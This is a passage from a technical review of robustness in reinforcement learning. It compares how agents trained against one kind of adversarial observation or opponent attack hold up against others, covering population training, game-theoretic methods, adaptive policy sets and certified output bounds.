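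Forgetting is another cause, and the car example shows a simple form of it. Suppose the agent and the attacker take turns, each responding fully to the other's latest move. The best attack on an agent that drives fast is to show "middle" for left, and the agent learns to swerve in response. The best attack then becomes showing "middle" for right. When the agent trains on an equal mix of this new attack and clean cases, driving fast averages 10, driving slowly 6.5 and swerving 4.5. The agent therefore goes back to driving fast, and the first attack works again. It never learns to drive slowly, and whenever training stops, it resists one of the two attacks and earns nothing under the other.

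Each policy change in this cycle is a sensible response to the latest data. Neural networks can also lose a skill they still need, because learning something new overwrites the weights the old skill depended on. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and Belaire and colleagues list it among the known drawbacks of training against particular attackers.

Limited network capacity may also contribute. A network of fixed size has to respond well to every attack and to clean observations. If two attacks produce similar observations that need different actions, the network must distinguish them precisely, and it may do so badly or perform worse when there is no attack. A larger network could help with that, but not in the car example, where the two attacks produce exactly the same observation. The agent would need more information there, such as a memory of earlier reports. The effect of capacity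 is hard to isolate in experiments because changing the network's size also changes how well the agent learns the task.

The car example has only one decision, so it leaves out another cause of failure. Over many steps, an attack changes where the agent goes as well as what it sees. The agent learns to recover from the situations that attacks in training lead it into. Another kind of attack may lead it into new situations, where the network has had no practice even with true observations. For instance, a walking robot trained against attacks that tip it forwards may never have learned to recover from leaning back.

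### Random noise, and two papers that disagree

Belaire and colleagues make the sweeping claim that reactive methods are robust only to the attackers they train against. They cite two earlier works as support for the point that new attackers remain effective. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) studied the question for images, before most of the defences compared here existed. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studied hostile opponents in two-player games. Neither work tests false observations on a reinforcement learning agent, so the direct evidence comes from Belaire and colleagues' own experiment.

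They took PA-ATLA, the reactive method in which a learned attacker chooses harmful actions to induce, and tested it under random noise, which should be one of the weakest attacks there is. The agent lost about half its return. Two proactive agents, the one from Liang and colleagues (WocaR) and a regret-based one (RAD-PPO), lost almost nothing. Sun and colleagues had also tested PA-ATLA under random noise, and their results look very different:

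| Agent | Tested by | Hopper, no attack | Hopper, random noise | HalfCheetah, no attack | HalfCheetah, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA | Belaire and colleagues | 3449 | 1564 (ε = 0.15) | 6289 | 3414 (ε = 0.15) |
| PA-ATLA | Sun and colleagues | 3449 | 3325 (ε = 0.075) | 6289 | 6215 (ε = 0.15) |
| Ordinary PPO | Sun and colleagues | 3167 | 2101 (ε = 0.075) | 7117 | 5486 (ε = 0.15) |
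| WocaR | Belaire and colleagues | 3136 | 3242 (ε = 0.15) | 3993 | 4128 (ε = 0.15) |
| RAD-PPO | Belaire and colleagues | 3473 | 3415 (ε = 0.15) | 4426 | 4387 (ε = 0.15) |

In Hopper, Belaire and colleagues used an attack budget of 0.15, twice the usual 0.075 at which Sun and colleagues trained and tested. The fall to 1564 may therefore be due to the larger budget rather than the new kind of attack. The two proactive agents did withstand the larger budget, which counts in their favour but doesn't show that the new kind of attack caused the fall.

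A difference in budget cannot explain the discrepancy on HalfCheetah, because both papers used 0.15. They also report identical nominal returns, yet noise reduced the agent's return by 46% in one paper and 1% in the other. The 46% drop, to 3414, is hard to reconcile with Sun and colleagues' other results. Their PA-ATLA agent still earned 3840 under PA-AD, the most damaging of the five attacks they tried on it. If 3414 is right, random noise did more harm than an attacker trained to do harm with the same budget, and the defended agent lost a larger share of its return to noise than an ordinary PPO agent, which kept 77%.

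Several differences between the two groups' tests could explain the conflict. They may have used different types of noise. Changing every coordinate by either −ε or ε, with a random sign, makes the typical perturbation about 1.7 times as long as drawing each change uniformly between −ε and ε. One group may have applied the budget to raw sensor readings and the other to rescaled ones. The groups may also have tested different trained agents. Running the same saved agent under both procedures would show whether the procedures account for the conflict. Until someone does this, the HalfCheetah figure is weak evidence against reactive training.

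The broader claim that reactive agents resist only the attacks they trained on is also too strong. In HalfCheetah, the PA-ATLA agent of Sun and colleagues earned a reward of 5961 under MAD and 5226 under Robust Sarsa. It had trained on neither attack, and both reduced its reward less than the attack it had trained on. Both are weaker attacks in general, so these results don't prove broad protection, but the training clearly carried over to some extent.

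### Stronger attackers with the same budget

Changing how the attacker searches while keeping its budget fixed tests the gap better than random noise, which doesn't search for weaknesses. The ATLA agent in Ant seemed to fail such a test when its return fell from 3765 under SA-RL, the attack it trained on, to 220 under PA-AD.

But agents that had trained against neither attack also did worse under PA-AD. The return of an agent trained with only the smoothness penalty dropped from 2511 under SA-RL to −1296 under PA-AD, slightly more than ATLA's did. An ordinary PPO agent also did much worse under PA-AD. PA-AD is the stronger attack in Ant, and this could explain most of ATLA's drop, with little of it due to the attack being new.

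The comparison is cleaner in Hopper, where PA-AD does more harm than SA-RL to the ordinary agent, the agent with only the penalty and the ATLA agent. But the PA-ATLA agent, which trained against PA-AD, earned 2521 under PA-AD and only 1529 under SA-RL. Training had apparently repaired the weaknesses that PA-AD finds most easily and left others that SA-RL could find. In the other three environments, however, PA-AD remained the more damaging attack even for the agent trained against it.

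Andam and colleagues later retrained PA-ATLA with their own code and tested it much more thoroughly, with 1296 PA-AD attackers, 600 SA-RL attackers and 432 Robust Sarsa attackers per agent. These are the lowest returns each type of attack produced:

| Environment | No attack | PA-AD (used in training) | SA-RL | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4294 | 2115 | 1934 | 2577 |
| Hopper | 3106 | 856 | 772 | 615 |
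| Walker2d | 5781 | 3737 | 4701 | 1624 |

In each environment, the worst result came from an attack that was not used in training, although PA-AD had by far the most attempts. The differences in HalfCheetah and Hopper are small compared with the variation between episodes. In Hopper, Robust Sarsa was also the most damaging attack for some agents trained on no attacks, so its strength there may have nothing to do with its absence from training.

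Walker2d is a more informative case, because PA-ATLA kept most of its return there against both attackers that plan ahead but lost nearly three quarters of it to Robust Sarsa, which looks ahead only through a value estimate. Robust Sarsa was also the most damaging of the three attacks for the other reactive agent and two of the proactive ones, but only by a few hundred points at most. An agent that resists more sophisticated attacks can evidently still be vulnerable to a simpler one. However, returns in Walker2d vary widely, and this result comes from one method in one environment.

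### Attacks with a different aim

In the tests so far, every attacker tried to lower the agent's reward. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that try to make a controller unsafe. The controllers had learned to earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost low. In CarCircle, a simulated car's safety cost rises by 1 for every time step it spends across a side boundary. In DroneRun, a simulated drone's safety cost rises when it leaves a corridor or flies too fast. A controller can become unsafe without losing any reward, since speeding often earns more.

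The attacker in this study had no access to the controller's network and could not try out perturbations on it. It learned from 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and from practice of its own in a copy of the task. Fan and colleagues tested it on an undefended controller and on six defended ones that other researchers had released. Three of those had trained on attacks or noise, and three had used versions of the smoothness penalty. The table gives the average safety cost per episode at a budget of 0.10, so lower is better:

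| Training | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Attacks guided by estimated reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Attacks guided by estimated safety cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Uniform random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Smoothness penalty (range over versions) | 0.8 to 56.1 | 9.9 to 15.3 | 0.0 to 28.6 |

Adversarial training worked well against random noise of matched size, cutting the cost in CarCircle from 48 to between 0.1 and 15. Under the new attack, the same controllers had costs of 65 to 72, compared with 96.8 for the undefended one, so they kept some protection, but far less. In DroneCircle, only one of the three adversarially trained controllers did better than the undefended one, and in DroneRun all three did worse.

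The DroneRun result is less dramatic than it looks. At this budget, the new attack did less harm to the undefended drone than random noise did. When Fan and colleagues doubled the budget, the undefended drone's cost rose from 65.6 to 256, so the lower figure makes the undefended controller look more robust than it is. Each entry also comes from a single trained controller, so a different training run might give a different ranking.

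The smoothness penalty reduced the cost in every task, although it used no more information about this attack than adversarial training did. The formal argument would predict this for an attack that stays inside N(s), since the penalty limits the response to all of N(s) at once. But in DroneRun, the penalty also lowered the reward without an attack from 1137 to 553, and Fan and colleagues excluded one version there because it earned almost no reward.

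### Teams that lose sight of each other

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest cross-test of attacks in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They used battles from the video game StarCraft II, in which each unit is an agent with a limited view. They trained teams of agents against several kinds of attack, then tested every team against every kind. One new attack splits the team into two groups, hides each group from the other, and sometimes replaces an agent's action with one that has little influence on the other group.

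The table shows the percentage of battles won in a scenario with eight marines on each side. FGSM falsifies observations. EGA and Wolfpack are earlier attacks that change the agents' actions, and Wolfpack spreads from one agent to the teammates that respond to it.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | EGA | Wolfpack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.8 | 75.7 | 70.8 | 14.6 | 7.3 |
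| FGSM | 98.0 | 96.5 | 86.4 | 41.7 | 10.4 |
| Learned observation attacker (ATLA) | 92.7 | 90.3 | 74.0 | 39.6 | 15.6 |
| EGA | 98.1 | 90.9 | 90.0 | 33.3 | 11.0 |
| Wolfpack | 96.5 | 92.7 | 93.7 | 85.5 | 13.5 |
| Smoothness penalty (ERNIE) | 96.9 | 90.7 | 83.4 | 26.7 | 6.2 |
| New attack (IBAL) | 99.3 | 95.6 | 97.6 | 79.0 | 88.4 |

Most reactive teams did well against the attack they trained on but far worse against the new one. The team trained on Wolfpack won 85.5% of battles under Wolfpack and 13.5% under the new attack. The team trained on FGSM won 96.5% under FGSM and 10.4% under the new attack. An undefended team won 7.3% under the new attack, so training on the older attacks gave almost no protection against it.

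Some protection carried over between the older attacks. The team trained against Wolfpack outperformed the team trained against EGA when both faced EGA, and it also did well under FGSM, which attacks observations rather than actions. How far training generalises seems to depend on what the attack forces the agents to learn. Wolfpack disrupts several agents in succession, and a team that can handle that can apparently handle milder disruption too. None of the older attacks forced a team to act while half its agents could not see the other half.

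The last two rows of the table show that proactive methods are not always more robust than reactive ones. The smoothness penalty is a proactive objective, but its team did worst under the new attack. Its stated set contains small changes to observations, while the new attack blanks out whole parts of the observation and also interferes with actions. This failure therefore counts toward the first bracket of the formula, because the set itself was too narrow. The team trained on the new attack is reactive by the definition used here, yet it won at least 79% of battles under every attack in the table.

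That team had an advantage because its designers already knew about the other attacks when they chose the one to train it on. No attack in the comparison was designed afterwards to exploit the team's weaknesses. But the team also did well in a test with no attacker. When one marine was missing from the start, it won 87% of battles, compared with 25% for the Wolfpack team and 13% for the undefended one.

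Lee and colleagues call their evaluation attacks "unseen" because they generated them with different random seeds from those used in training. The Wolfpack team won 85.5% of its battles against an attack that was unseen only in this sense, but 13.5% against one that met the stricter standard of belonging to a new category.

### New opponents for retrained agents

Two other lines of work concern opponents' behaviour rather than false observations. Missing information caused the car's failure, but it can't be the cause here, because the agent sees what its opponent is really doing. The agent fails because it hasn't learned a good response, even though one exists.

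Gleave and colleagues used simulated robots that play simple two-player games. In one, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had already trained against many earlier versions of its opponent. The researchers then fixed the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it, for less than 3% as many steps as the runner had trained. The new blocker never stood up, but lay on the ground in contorted positions. It won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

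The odd blocker won because of how it looked to the runner. When the researchers replaced the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed value, the runner won 99% of games against it. But against a normal blocker, the runner did worse with the position hidden than with it visible, so neither version of the runner is better against every opponent. In games like this, an agent can improve against its latest opponent without improving overall, and training can go round in circles as it did with the car.

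Gleave and colleagues retrained the victim against the new opponent, which protected it from that opponent. But when they ran the same attack method again, it produced another opponent that beat the retrained victim, this time by physically getting in the way. They saw some hope in this because the first opponent's strategy had stopped working, and suggested that several rounds of retraining might protect against a range of opponents.

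In their experiments, unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to beat the victim in the blocking game and two wrestling games. The hostile opponents produced patterns of activity in the victim's network that normal opponents did not. Opponents that moved at random or lay still were also unfamiliar, but they won less than 1% of the time in these games. To win, an opponent had to search for the particular unfamiliar behaviour that the victim handled badly.

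Go provides a longer-running test of reactive training, in which people supplied many of the attacks. Researchers had found that KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, misjudges certain positions in which stones form a ring, and that an opponent can win by steering the game towards them. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions of this kind, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more variations.

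In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) trained new opponents that beat the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023 and a stronger one from May 2024. Both networks had received more than twice as much adversarial training as the May 2023 network that earlier researchers had tested. One opponent won 91% of its games against the late-2023 network when KataGo used 512 steps of search per move. Instead of using the ring, it exploited a mistake in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones. A human expert could reproduce the attacks.

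Giving KataGo more search weakened this attack more than it weakened the ring attacks, so in that respect the new weakness was less serious. The special positions made up well under 1% of the training games, so it is unclear how much a larger share would have helped.

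## Does training against many attackers solve the problem?

Training against more attackers has helped with these failures in some experiments but not in others. Both the number of attackers and the weight that training gives to each matter.

### A group instead of one attacker

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot learning to walk east while an attacker creates wind from the north or south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall over when the wind stops. Making the attacker more random doesn't solve this, because the wind is still predictable with a little randomness, and the gusts cancel out with a lot. Either way, the robot never learns that a strong, steady wind could come from either side.

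Their method, robustness via adversary populations (RAP), trains n attackers alongside the agent. Let J(π, μ) be the return of policy π under attacker μ. The agent maximises its average return over the group,

(1/n) Σᵢ J(π, μᵢ),

while each attacker tries to minimise its own J(π, μᵢ). At the start of each episode the program picks one attacker at random, and the other attackers learn nothing from that episode. No term in the objective makes the attackers differ. They start from different random weights, and if the agent specialises too much against one of them, another can gain by attacking differently.

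These attackers disturb the agent's actions instead of its observations, so the results are only indirect evidence about attacks that use false observations. To test for overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues swapped attackers between training runs that differed only in their random seed. Agents trained against one attacker did well against their own but very badly against those from other runs, even though all the attackers had the same powers. Agents trained against three attackers were robust to both their own attackers and those from other runs.

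Three weak attackers could produce the same result, so the researchers also changed the friction of the robots' body parts, which the attackers probably could not imitate. In Hopper, the average return over eight such tests was 472 for an ordinary agent, 913 after training against one attacker, 1598 against three and 1565 against five. In HalfCheetah, training against one attacker barely raised the return (from 5592 to 5664), but training against five raised it to 6406. In Ant, training against several attackers was hardly better than training against one. Some protection therefore carried over to a different kind of disturbance. Training directly on random masses and frictions did slightly better than training against several attackers in Hopper and clearly better in Ant, but far worse in HalfCheetah.

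Maximizing the average reward over the group can also produce the wrong policy, even if the group contains every possible attack. Suppose the car from the three-lane example trains on equal shares of true reports, reports that hide an obstacle on the left, and reports that hide one on the right. The average reward is 6.7 for driving fast, 6.3 for driving slowly and 5.7 for swerving. The car therefore learns to drive fast, and still earns nothing when the obstacle is on the left.

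### Giving more weight to dangerous attackers

Game theory offers a way to choose the weights. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, treat training as a game in which the attacker gains whatever the agent loses. Their method, GRAD, keeps one pool of agents and another of attackers:

1. Play every agent against every attacker and record the returns.
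2. Find an equilibrium for the two pools, which is a random mix of agents and a random mix of attackers such that neither side can do better by changing its mix.
3. Train a new agent against the mix of attackers and a new attacker against the mix of agents, and add both to the pools.
4. Repeat until the newcomers bring almost no improvement.

In the car example, this procedure finds the safe policy. It starts with a car that drives fast and an attacker that does nothing. It then adds to the pools an attack that hides an obstacle on the left, swerving as the response, and an attack that hides an obstacle on the right. The equilibrium mix now uses the left attack 5/9 of the time and the right attack 4/9 of the time, so driving fast and swerving both average about 4.4. Driving slowly earns 6 against this mix and joins the pool, and after that neither attack can push the car below 6. GRAD avoids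 the cycling of plain alternating training because it keeps the old attacks in its pool.

Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium if episodes have a fixed length, the agent chooses from a finite list of actions and each added strategy is close to the best possible response. Under these conditions there are only finitely many strategies, and every round that hasn't converged must add a new one. The number of strategies can still be enormous. The proof also doesn't apply to the simulated robots in the experiments, because their actions are continuous.

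The attacks in these experiments change gradually, as real wind does. If pₜ is the perturbation at step t, the attacker must respect the usual budget and also

‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε̄,

where ε̄ is usually a fifth of ε. Such attacks are "temporally coupled". A perfect attacker would gain nothing from the extra restriction, since it could already choose gradual changes. A learned attacker may gain, because it has fewer options to search and because a steady push in one direction can topple a robot that would recover from alternating pushes. WocaR, a proactive agent that had done well in earlier tests, tended to fall to one side.

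Under these attacks, GRAD's average return was 45% higher than the strongest competitor's. One competitor was a PA-ATLA agent trained on coupled attacks, so GRAD didn't win merely because it had seen such attacks before. Another test limited the average of the last ten perturbations, an attack that was new to GRAD but closely related to the one it trained on. GRAD's lead over the better of PA-ATLA and WocaR ranged from 5% in HalfCheetah to 36% in Humanoid, a simulated human figure.

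The designer still has to choose the category of attack. Liang and colleagues trained separate GRAD agents for false observations, altered actions and both. They also tested GRAD on robots with altered bodies. Stiffer joints did only moderate harm in Hopper and Walker2d, but limiting the range of an actuator in HalfCheetah cut the return from 6047 to 1369. This test was also hard for two agents designed to handle errors in the simulator, whose returns were even lower, at 768 and 1143.

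GRAD trains for 10 million steps in the smaller environments and 20 million in Ant and Humanoid, which takes about 20 and 40 hours on one graphics processor. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham criticise this training time in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024). They add that game-theoretic methods assume an attacker is always present, which can make the agent too cautious. For example, the car that always drives slowly earns 7 instead of 10 when nobody attacks. In the robot experiments, however, GRAD's nominal return was similar to that of the other robust agents.

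### Switching between policies after deployment

An agent that can change its policy during deployment needn't be cautious all the time. In *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) train a small set of policies and let the agent find out which one works best against the attacker it meets. They call the method PROTECTED.

A policy is "dominated" if some random mix of the others earns at least as much against every attacker. The agent can do without such a policy, so the set must leave it out. In the car example, driving slowly dominates stopping. Driving slowly isn't itself dominated, because no mix of driving fast and swerving earns 6 against both attacks.

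To extend the set, the algorithm searches for a new policy and an attacker together, choosing the pair in which the new policy beats the best existing policy by the widest margin. Unlike the attacker in ATLA, this one looks for conditions in which the current set misses the most reward, and these may not be the conditions that do the most damage. In the experiments, PA-AD supplied the attackers and the set had five policies.

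After deployment, the agent begins with equal weights. It draws one policy at random, follows it for a whole episode and observes the total reward R. An algorithm called EXP3 then sets each policy's weight in proportion to

exp(η Σ R̂),

where η controls the speed of adaptation and the sum runs over past episodes. For the policy that the agent used in an episode, R̂ is R divided by the probability of drawing that policy, and for all others it is zero. The division compensates for the fact that the agent sees fewer results from policies it rarely draws. The agent doesn't need to know what the attack is, and the networks themselves don't change.

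Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the agent loses per episode, on average, compared with the best fixed policy for the attacks it meets:

loss ≤ 2H √(K log K / T) + Gap.

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, K is the number of policies, T is the number of episodes, and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. The first term is the return lost while finding the best policy in the set, and it shrinks with experience. With five policies and 800 episodes it is still about 0.2H, a fifth of the largest possible return, although the agent learned faster in the experiments than the formula guarantees. "Gap" is the largest difference, across attackers, between the return of the best possible policy and that of the best policy in the set, and adaptation does not reduce it.

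A set with almost no gap may have to be huge. The researchers construct a task with two states in which the attacker decides at each step whether to swap them, so an episode of H steps has 2ᴴ possible patterns of attack. Any set of fewer than 2ᴴ policies leaves a gap of at least 1/4. With 20 steps, getting below that gap takes over a million policies. But the gap is only a quarter of the reward from a single step, so the result rules out near-perfect small sets but doesn't show that small sets perform badly.

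To check whether adaptation alone explained their results, Liu and colleagues gave the same adaptation algorithm to a set of three existing agents (ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR):

| Set of policies | Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three existing agents | SA-RL | 2442 | 4069 | 5369 | 3889 |
| PROTECTED | SA-RL | 2526 | 6085 | 5089 | 4524 |
| Three existing agents | PA-AD | 2627 | 3158 | 4328 | 3246 |
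| PROTECTED | PA-AD | 2896 | 5803 | 4411 | 4312 |

PROTECTED did much better in Walker2d and Ant, including under SA-RL, which wasn't used in its training. In the other two environments the difference was small, and in HalfCheetah the existing agents did better under SA-RL. PROTECTED's Walker2d score under PA-AD is uncertain, because the paper's appendix gives 4239 instead of 5803. Even the lower score would be higher than those of the three existing agents.

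### The cost of learning under attack

In these experiments, the agent needed up to 800 episodes to settle on the best policy. Belaire and colleagues object that a self-driving car can't go through hundreds of complete drives under attack to find out which policy is safe. PROTECTED also changes policy only between episodes, so if an attack causes a crash, the agent can adapt only afterwards.

Belaire and colleagues tested a version of PROTECTED without adaptation. Under PA-AD, its return was 2331 in HalfCheetah and 4480 in Walker2d, compared with 4411 and 5803 for the adaptive version. The adaptive version's returns are identical to those Liu and colleagues published, while Belaire and colleagues trained their own attackers, so differences between the attackers may explain part of the gap. It still seems likely that PROTECTED relies heavily on adaptation.

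This kind of adaptation is reasonable when a failed episode does little harm and the same attacker returns repeatedly. A parcel-sorting robot, for example, could drop some parcels while it learned. The operator also needs a reward measure that the attacker can't falsify, such as a count of parcels that arrive in the right place. If the count came from a camera the attacker was manipulating, the agent could shift its weight towards a bad policy. The attack can change over time. In Ant, Liu and colleagues switched PA-AD on and off at various intervals, and PROTECTED adjusted its policy weights well enough to get a higher average reward than fixed policies.

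### A cross-test in traffic

Two 2026 studies compare training methods by testing each trained agent under attacks from other methods. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) does this in simulated driving. The attacker controls another vehicle, which the agent's car observes correctly, so the attacks create hazardous situations rather than false observations.

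The study's own method, ADV-0, begins with a model that generates realistic paths for other vehicles. For each scene, ADV-0 generates several paths, uses the car's recent behaviour to estimate its return against each one, and favours those that would lower the return. As the car improves, ADV-0 also updates the model to generate more harmful paths, with a penalty for moving too far from normal traffic. Most earlier methods look only for collisions, but ADV-0 can also find situations where the car stalls or leaves the road.

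The researchers trained cars with six reinforcement learning algorithms, using five random seeds for each. The table gives the average percentage of test scenes that ended in a crash. CAT and SAGE are earlier methods for generating dangerous traffic, and none of the cars trained on SAGE.

| Training | Recorded traffic | Heuristic attack | SAGE | CAT | ADV-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 20.9 | 31.0 | 33.9 | 36.8 | 37.4 |
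| Heuristic attack | 20.1 | 27.9 | 31.2 | 31.1 | 33.1 |
| CAT | 18.3 | 26.1 | 30.7 | 31.3 | 33.2 |
| ADV-0, fixed generator | 16.7 | 23.9 | 27.0 | 29.9 | 31.7 |
| ADV-0, full method | 15.9 | 21.7 | 26.3 | 27.1 | 28.9 |

Most of the benefit of training against one attack carried over to the others, probably because all of these attacks involve another vehicle driving dangerously. Training on CAT reduced crashes by 5.5 percentage points under CAT, 4.9 under the heuristic attack and 3.2 under SAGE. The car trained on the heuristic attack crashed more often under that attack than the car trained on CAT did. Some attacks were harder than others for every car. These crash rates hardly support the paper's conclusion that cars trained by the older methods often do well against their own attacks and worse against unfamiliar ones.

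The full version of ADV-0 had the lowest crash rate in every column, so it seems useful to keep generating new attacks as the car improves. It also did best on dangerous scenes taken from real traffic recordings. When the other vehicles could react to the car, ADV-0 had near misses in 63% of these scenes, compared with 83% for CAT and 90% for training on recorded traffic.

The paper also proves a lower bound on the car's return in real traffic:

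J_real ≥ J_attack − [√2 γ V_max / (1 − γ)] √D.

Here V_max is the largest possible value, and D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the attack generator has moved from the model of normal traffic. The proof assumes that real traffic also stays close to that model. Even with this assumption, the bound is very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, the number in front of √D is about 140 times V_max, so the guaranteed return drops to zero or less once D exceeds roughly 0.00005.

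### A cross-test with false sensor readings

*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) studies observation attacks on a simulated wind farm with two turbines. The front turbine slows the wind reaching the rear one. A central controller can turn the front turbine slightly to steer the slow air away from the rear turbine, which may raise the total output. The attacker falsifies readings of wind speed, wind direction, turbine angle and power. At each step, it can change the error in a reading by at most a tenth of the maximum allowed error, so the attacks build up gradually, like those used with GRAD.

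The researchers compared three ways to train controllers and attackers. In the "arms race", each new controller trains only against the latest attacker. In "synthetic self play", the controller trains against an opponent drawn at random each episode from a growing pool of all earlier attackers plus random noise. In "self-play", one controller and one attacker learn at the same time. The researchers ran every controller against every attacker produced by the same method, in five standard wind conditions. They then tested the best controllers from each method, plus a controller trained only on random noise, against the best attackers from each method.

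Training against a pool of attackers did not give the best result in the final comparison. In its worst case, the best arms-race controller still produced 7.9% more power than turbines without any steering. Other controllers lost 32% and 39% in their worst cases, and the one trained on noise had the larger loss. In one attack on the noise-trained controller, false readings, including zero power from the rear turbine, caused it to command angles so extreme that they would probably break a real machine. Under the same attacker, the arms-race controller produced about 16% more than the baseline.

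This is surprising, since the arms race discards old attackers and should be the most likely to forget. Some of its later controllers did forget, performing badly with accurate sensors or with random noise, though another round of training sometimes restored the lost skill. The winner was number 7 in the sequence. Quick and colleagues chose it for its average score against the arms-race attackers in the same five wind conditions, which favours a controller that happened to suit the test. They also warn that results vary greatly between random seeds and that a new run would almost certainly turn out differently. The study shows that a pool is not always better, but it can't establish that the arms race is the best method.

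### Attacks outside the pool

A varied pool makes it harder for the agent to rely on the habits of one opponent, and it keeps old attacks in training. It can also protect against attackers that aren't in the pool if they are similar enough to some that are. Suppose that for every attacker in M, the pool G contains one under which the return of any policy differs by at most δ. Then

W(M) ≤ W(G) + δ,

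so the worst loss within the budget is at most δ larger than the worst loss against the pool. This would be a real guarantee if δ were known and small. But finding δ means searching all of M, and training uses a pool precisely because it can't do that. Moving each of the 111 coordinates in Ant's observation up or down by ε already gives about 2.6 × 10³³ possible perturbations at a single step. A few attackers can represent so many only if most of them have much the same effect on the agent.

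The inequality doesn't cover attackers outside M. In the car example, GRAD's policy is safe when the report is wrong by one lane. But if an attacker removed the obstacle from the report, the road would appear empty, and the car has never needed to slow down on an empty road. Adding this attack to the pool would fix the problem, but someone would have to think of it first. Protection may carry over to a new category of attack, as it partly did when Vinitsky and colleagues changed the friction, but training against the pool doesn't guarantee this.

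One controller in the wind-farm study never trained against an attack, and its guarantee didn't depend on a pool of attackers. It calculates the best turbine angles with a built-in simulation. The researchers set it up so that false readings could affect this calculation but not the true wind direction from which the turbines measure their angles. By their account, sensor errors could at worst cancel the benefit of steering. Several attackers did cancel it, but none pushed the output much below that of turbines without steering.

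## How can an agent be made robust without generating attacks?

The wind-farm controller did not need training against attacks because its designers could limit the effect of a false reading in advance. A neural network is harder to analyse, but an algorithm can compute limits on its output that hold for every observation in N(s). The defences below use these limits either to guide the policy's training or to choose safer actions afterwards.

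### Bounds on a network's output

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the results, and usually passes the sum through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Interval bound propagation works out the smallest and largest value each unit can take, layer by layer from the input to the output.

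Suppose a tiny network receives a single number x and computes the value of an action as

Q = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(2x − 1).

The agent observes x = 1 and the budget is 0.2, so the true x lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The first sum then lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and the second between 0.6 and 1.4. Both are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing. The lower bound on Q is 1.8 − 1.4 = 0.4 and the upper bound is 2.2 − 0.6 = 1.6.

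These bounds are valid but too wide. The lower bound combines the first sum's value at x = 0.8 with the second sum's value at x = 1.2, but x can't be both. Q equals 2 − x throughout this range, so Q lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Interval propagation doesn't account for both units depending on the same input, and the extra width tends to build up in a deep network.

Convex relaxation usually gives tighter bounds. Its fast versions bound each unit by linear functions of the input, so shared terms can cancel, and here they recover 2 − x exactly. They become approximate when a sum may be either positive or negative, because the ReLU bends at zero. For example, if a sum y lies between −1 and 3, the method encloses ReLU(y) between two parallel lines, 0.75y and 0.75(y + 1). Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) explain in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*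 that computing exact bounds is NP-complete and therefore too slow for many robots. The linear method they adapted can take under 0.2 seconds to check how a network that reads handwritten digits responds to changes in one image.

Suppose the agent also has a second action, whose value lies between 0.1 and 0.6. The linear bounds guarantee that the first action is worth at least 0.8, so it has the higher value whatever the attacker shows within the budget. The interval bounds guarantee only 0.4, which is too low to prove this, but that doesn't mean a successful attack exists.

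Training can also adjust the network's weights to narrow the bounds, because the bounds have gradients. The budget often starts at zero and rises gradually during training. Andam and colleagues, for instance, reached the full budget three quarters of the way through.

### SA-Reg: penalising changes of action

The smoothness penalty described in earlier sections is also called the state-adversarial regulariser, or SA-Reg. Zhang and colleagues based it on the total variation distance, which measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ. The distance is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. If a car brakes with probability 0.9 on the true observation and 0.6 on a false one, and otherwise accelerates, the distance is 0.3.

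Let D(s) be the largest distance that any observation in N(s) can cause. Let J_nom be the nominal return and J_worst the return under the worst attacker who stays within N(s). The theorem behind SA-Reg then says

J_nom − J_worst ≤ [2R_max / (1 − γ)²] × average of D(s),

where R_max is the largest size of a single reward and the average runs over states the agent visits when nobody attacks. This is the corrected form from Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They found a missing factor in the 2020 proof, though at γ = 0.99 it changes the constant by only about 1%.

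The guarantee is very weak. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the return can't exceed 100, but the constant in the bound is 20,000, so the bound is informative only if the average of D(s) is below 0.005. It is mainly useful for showing what training should reduce.

For a PPO agent with continuous actions, the network outputs an average action m(s), and the agent adds random variation with standard deviation σ. The penalty at each visited state is

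½ max Σᵢ (mᵢ(z) − mᵢ(s))² / σᵢ², with z in N(s),

where i runs over the coordinates of the action. For a DQN, the penalty looks for the false observation that brings another action closest to overtaking the preferred one, and it stops pushing once the preferred action leads by a fixed margin.

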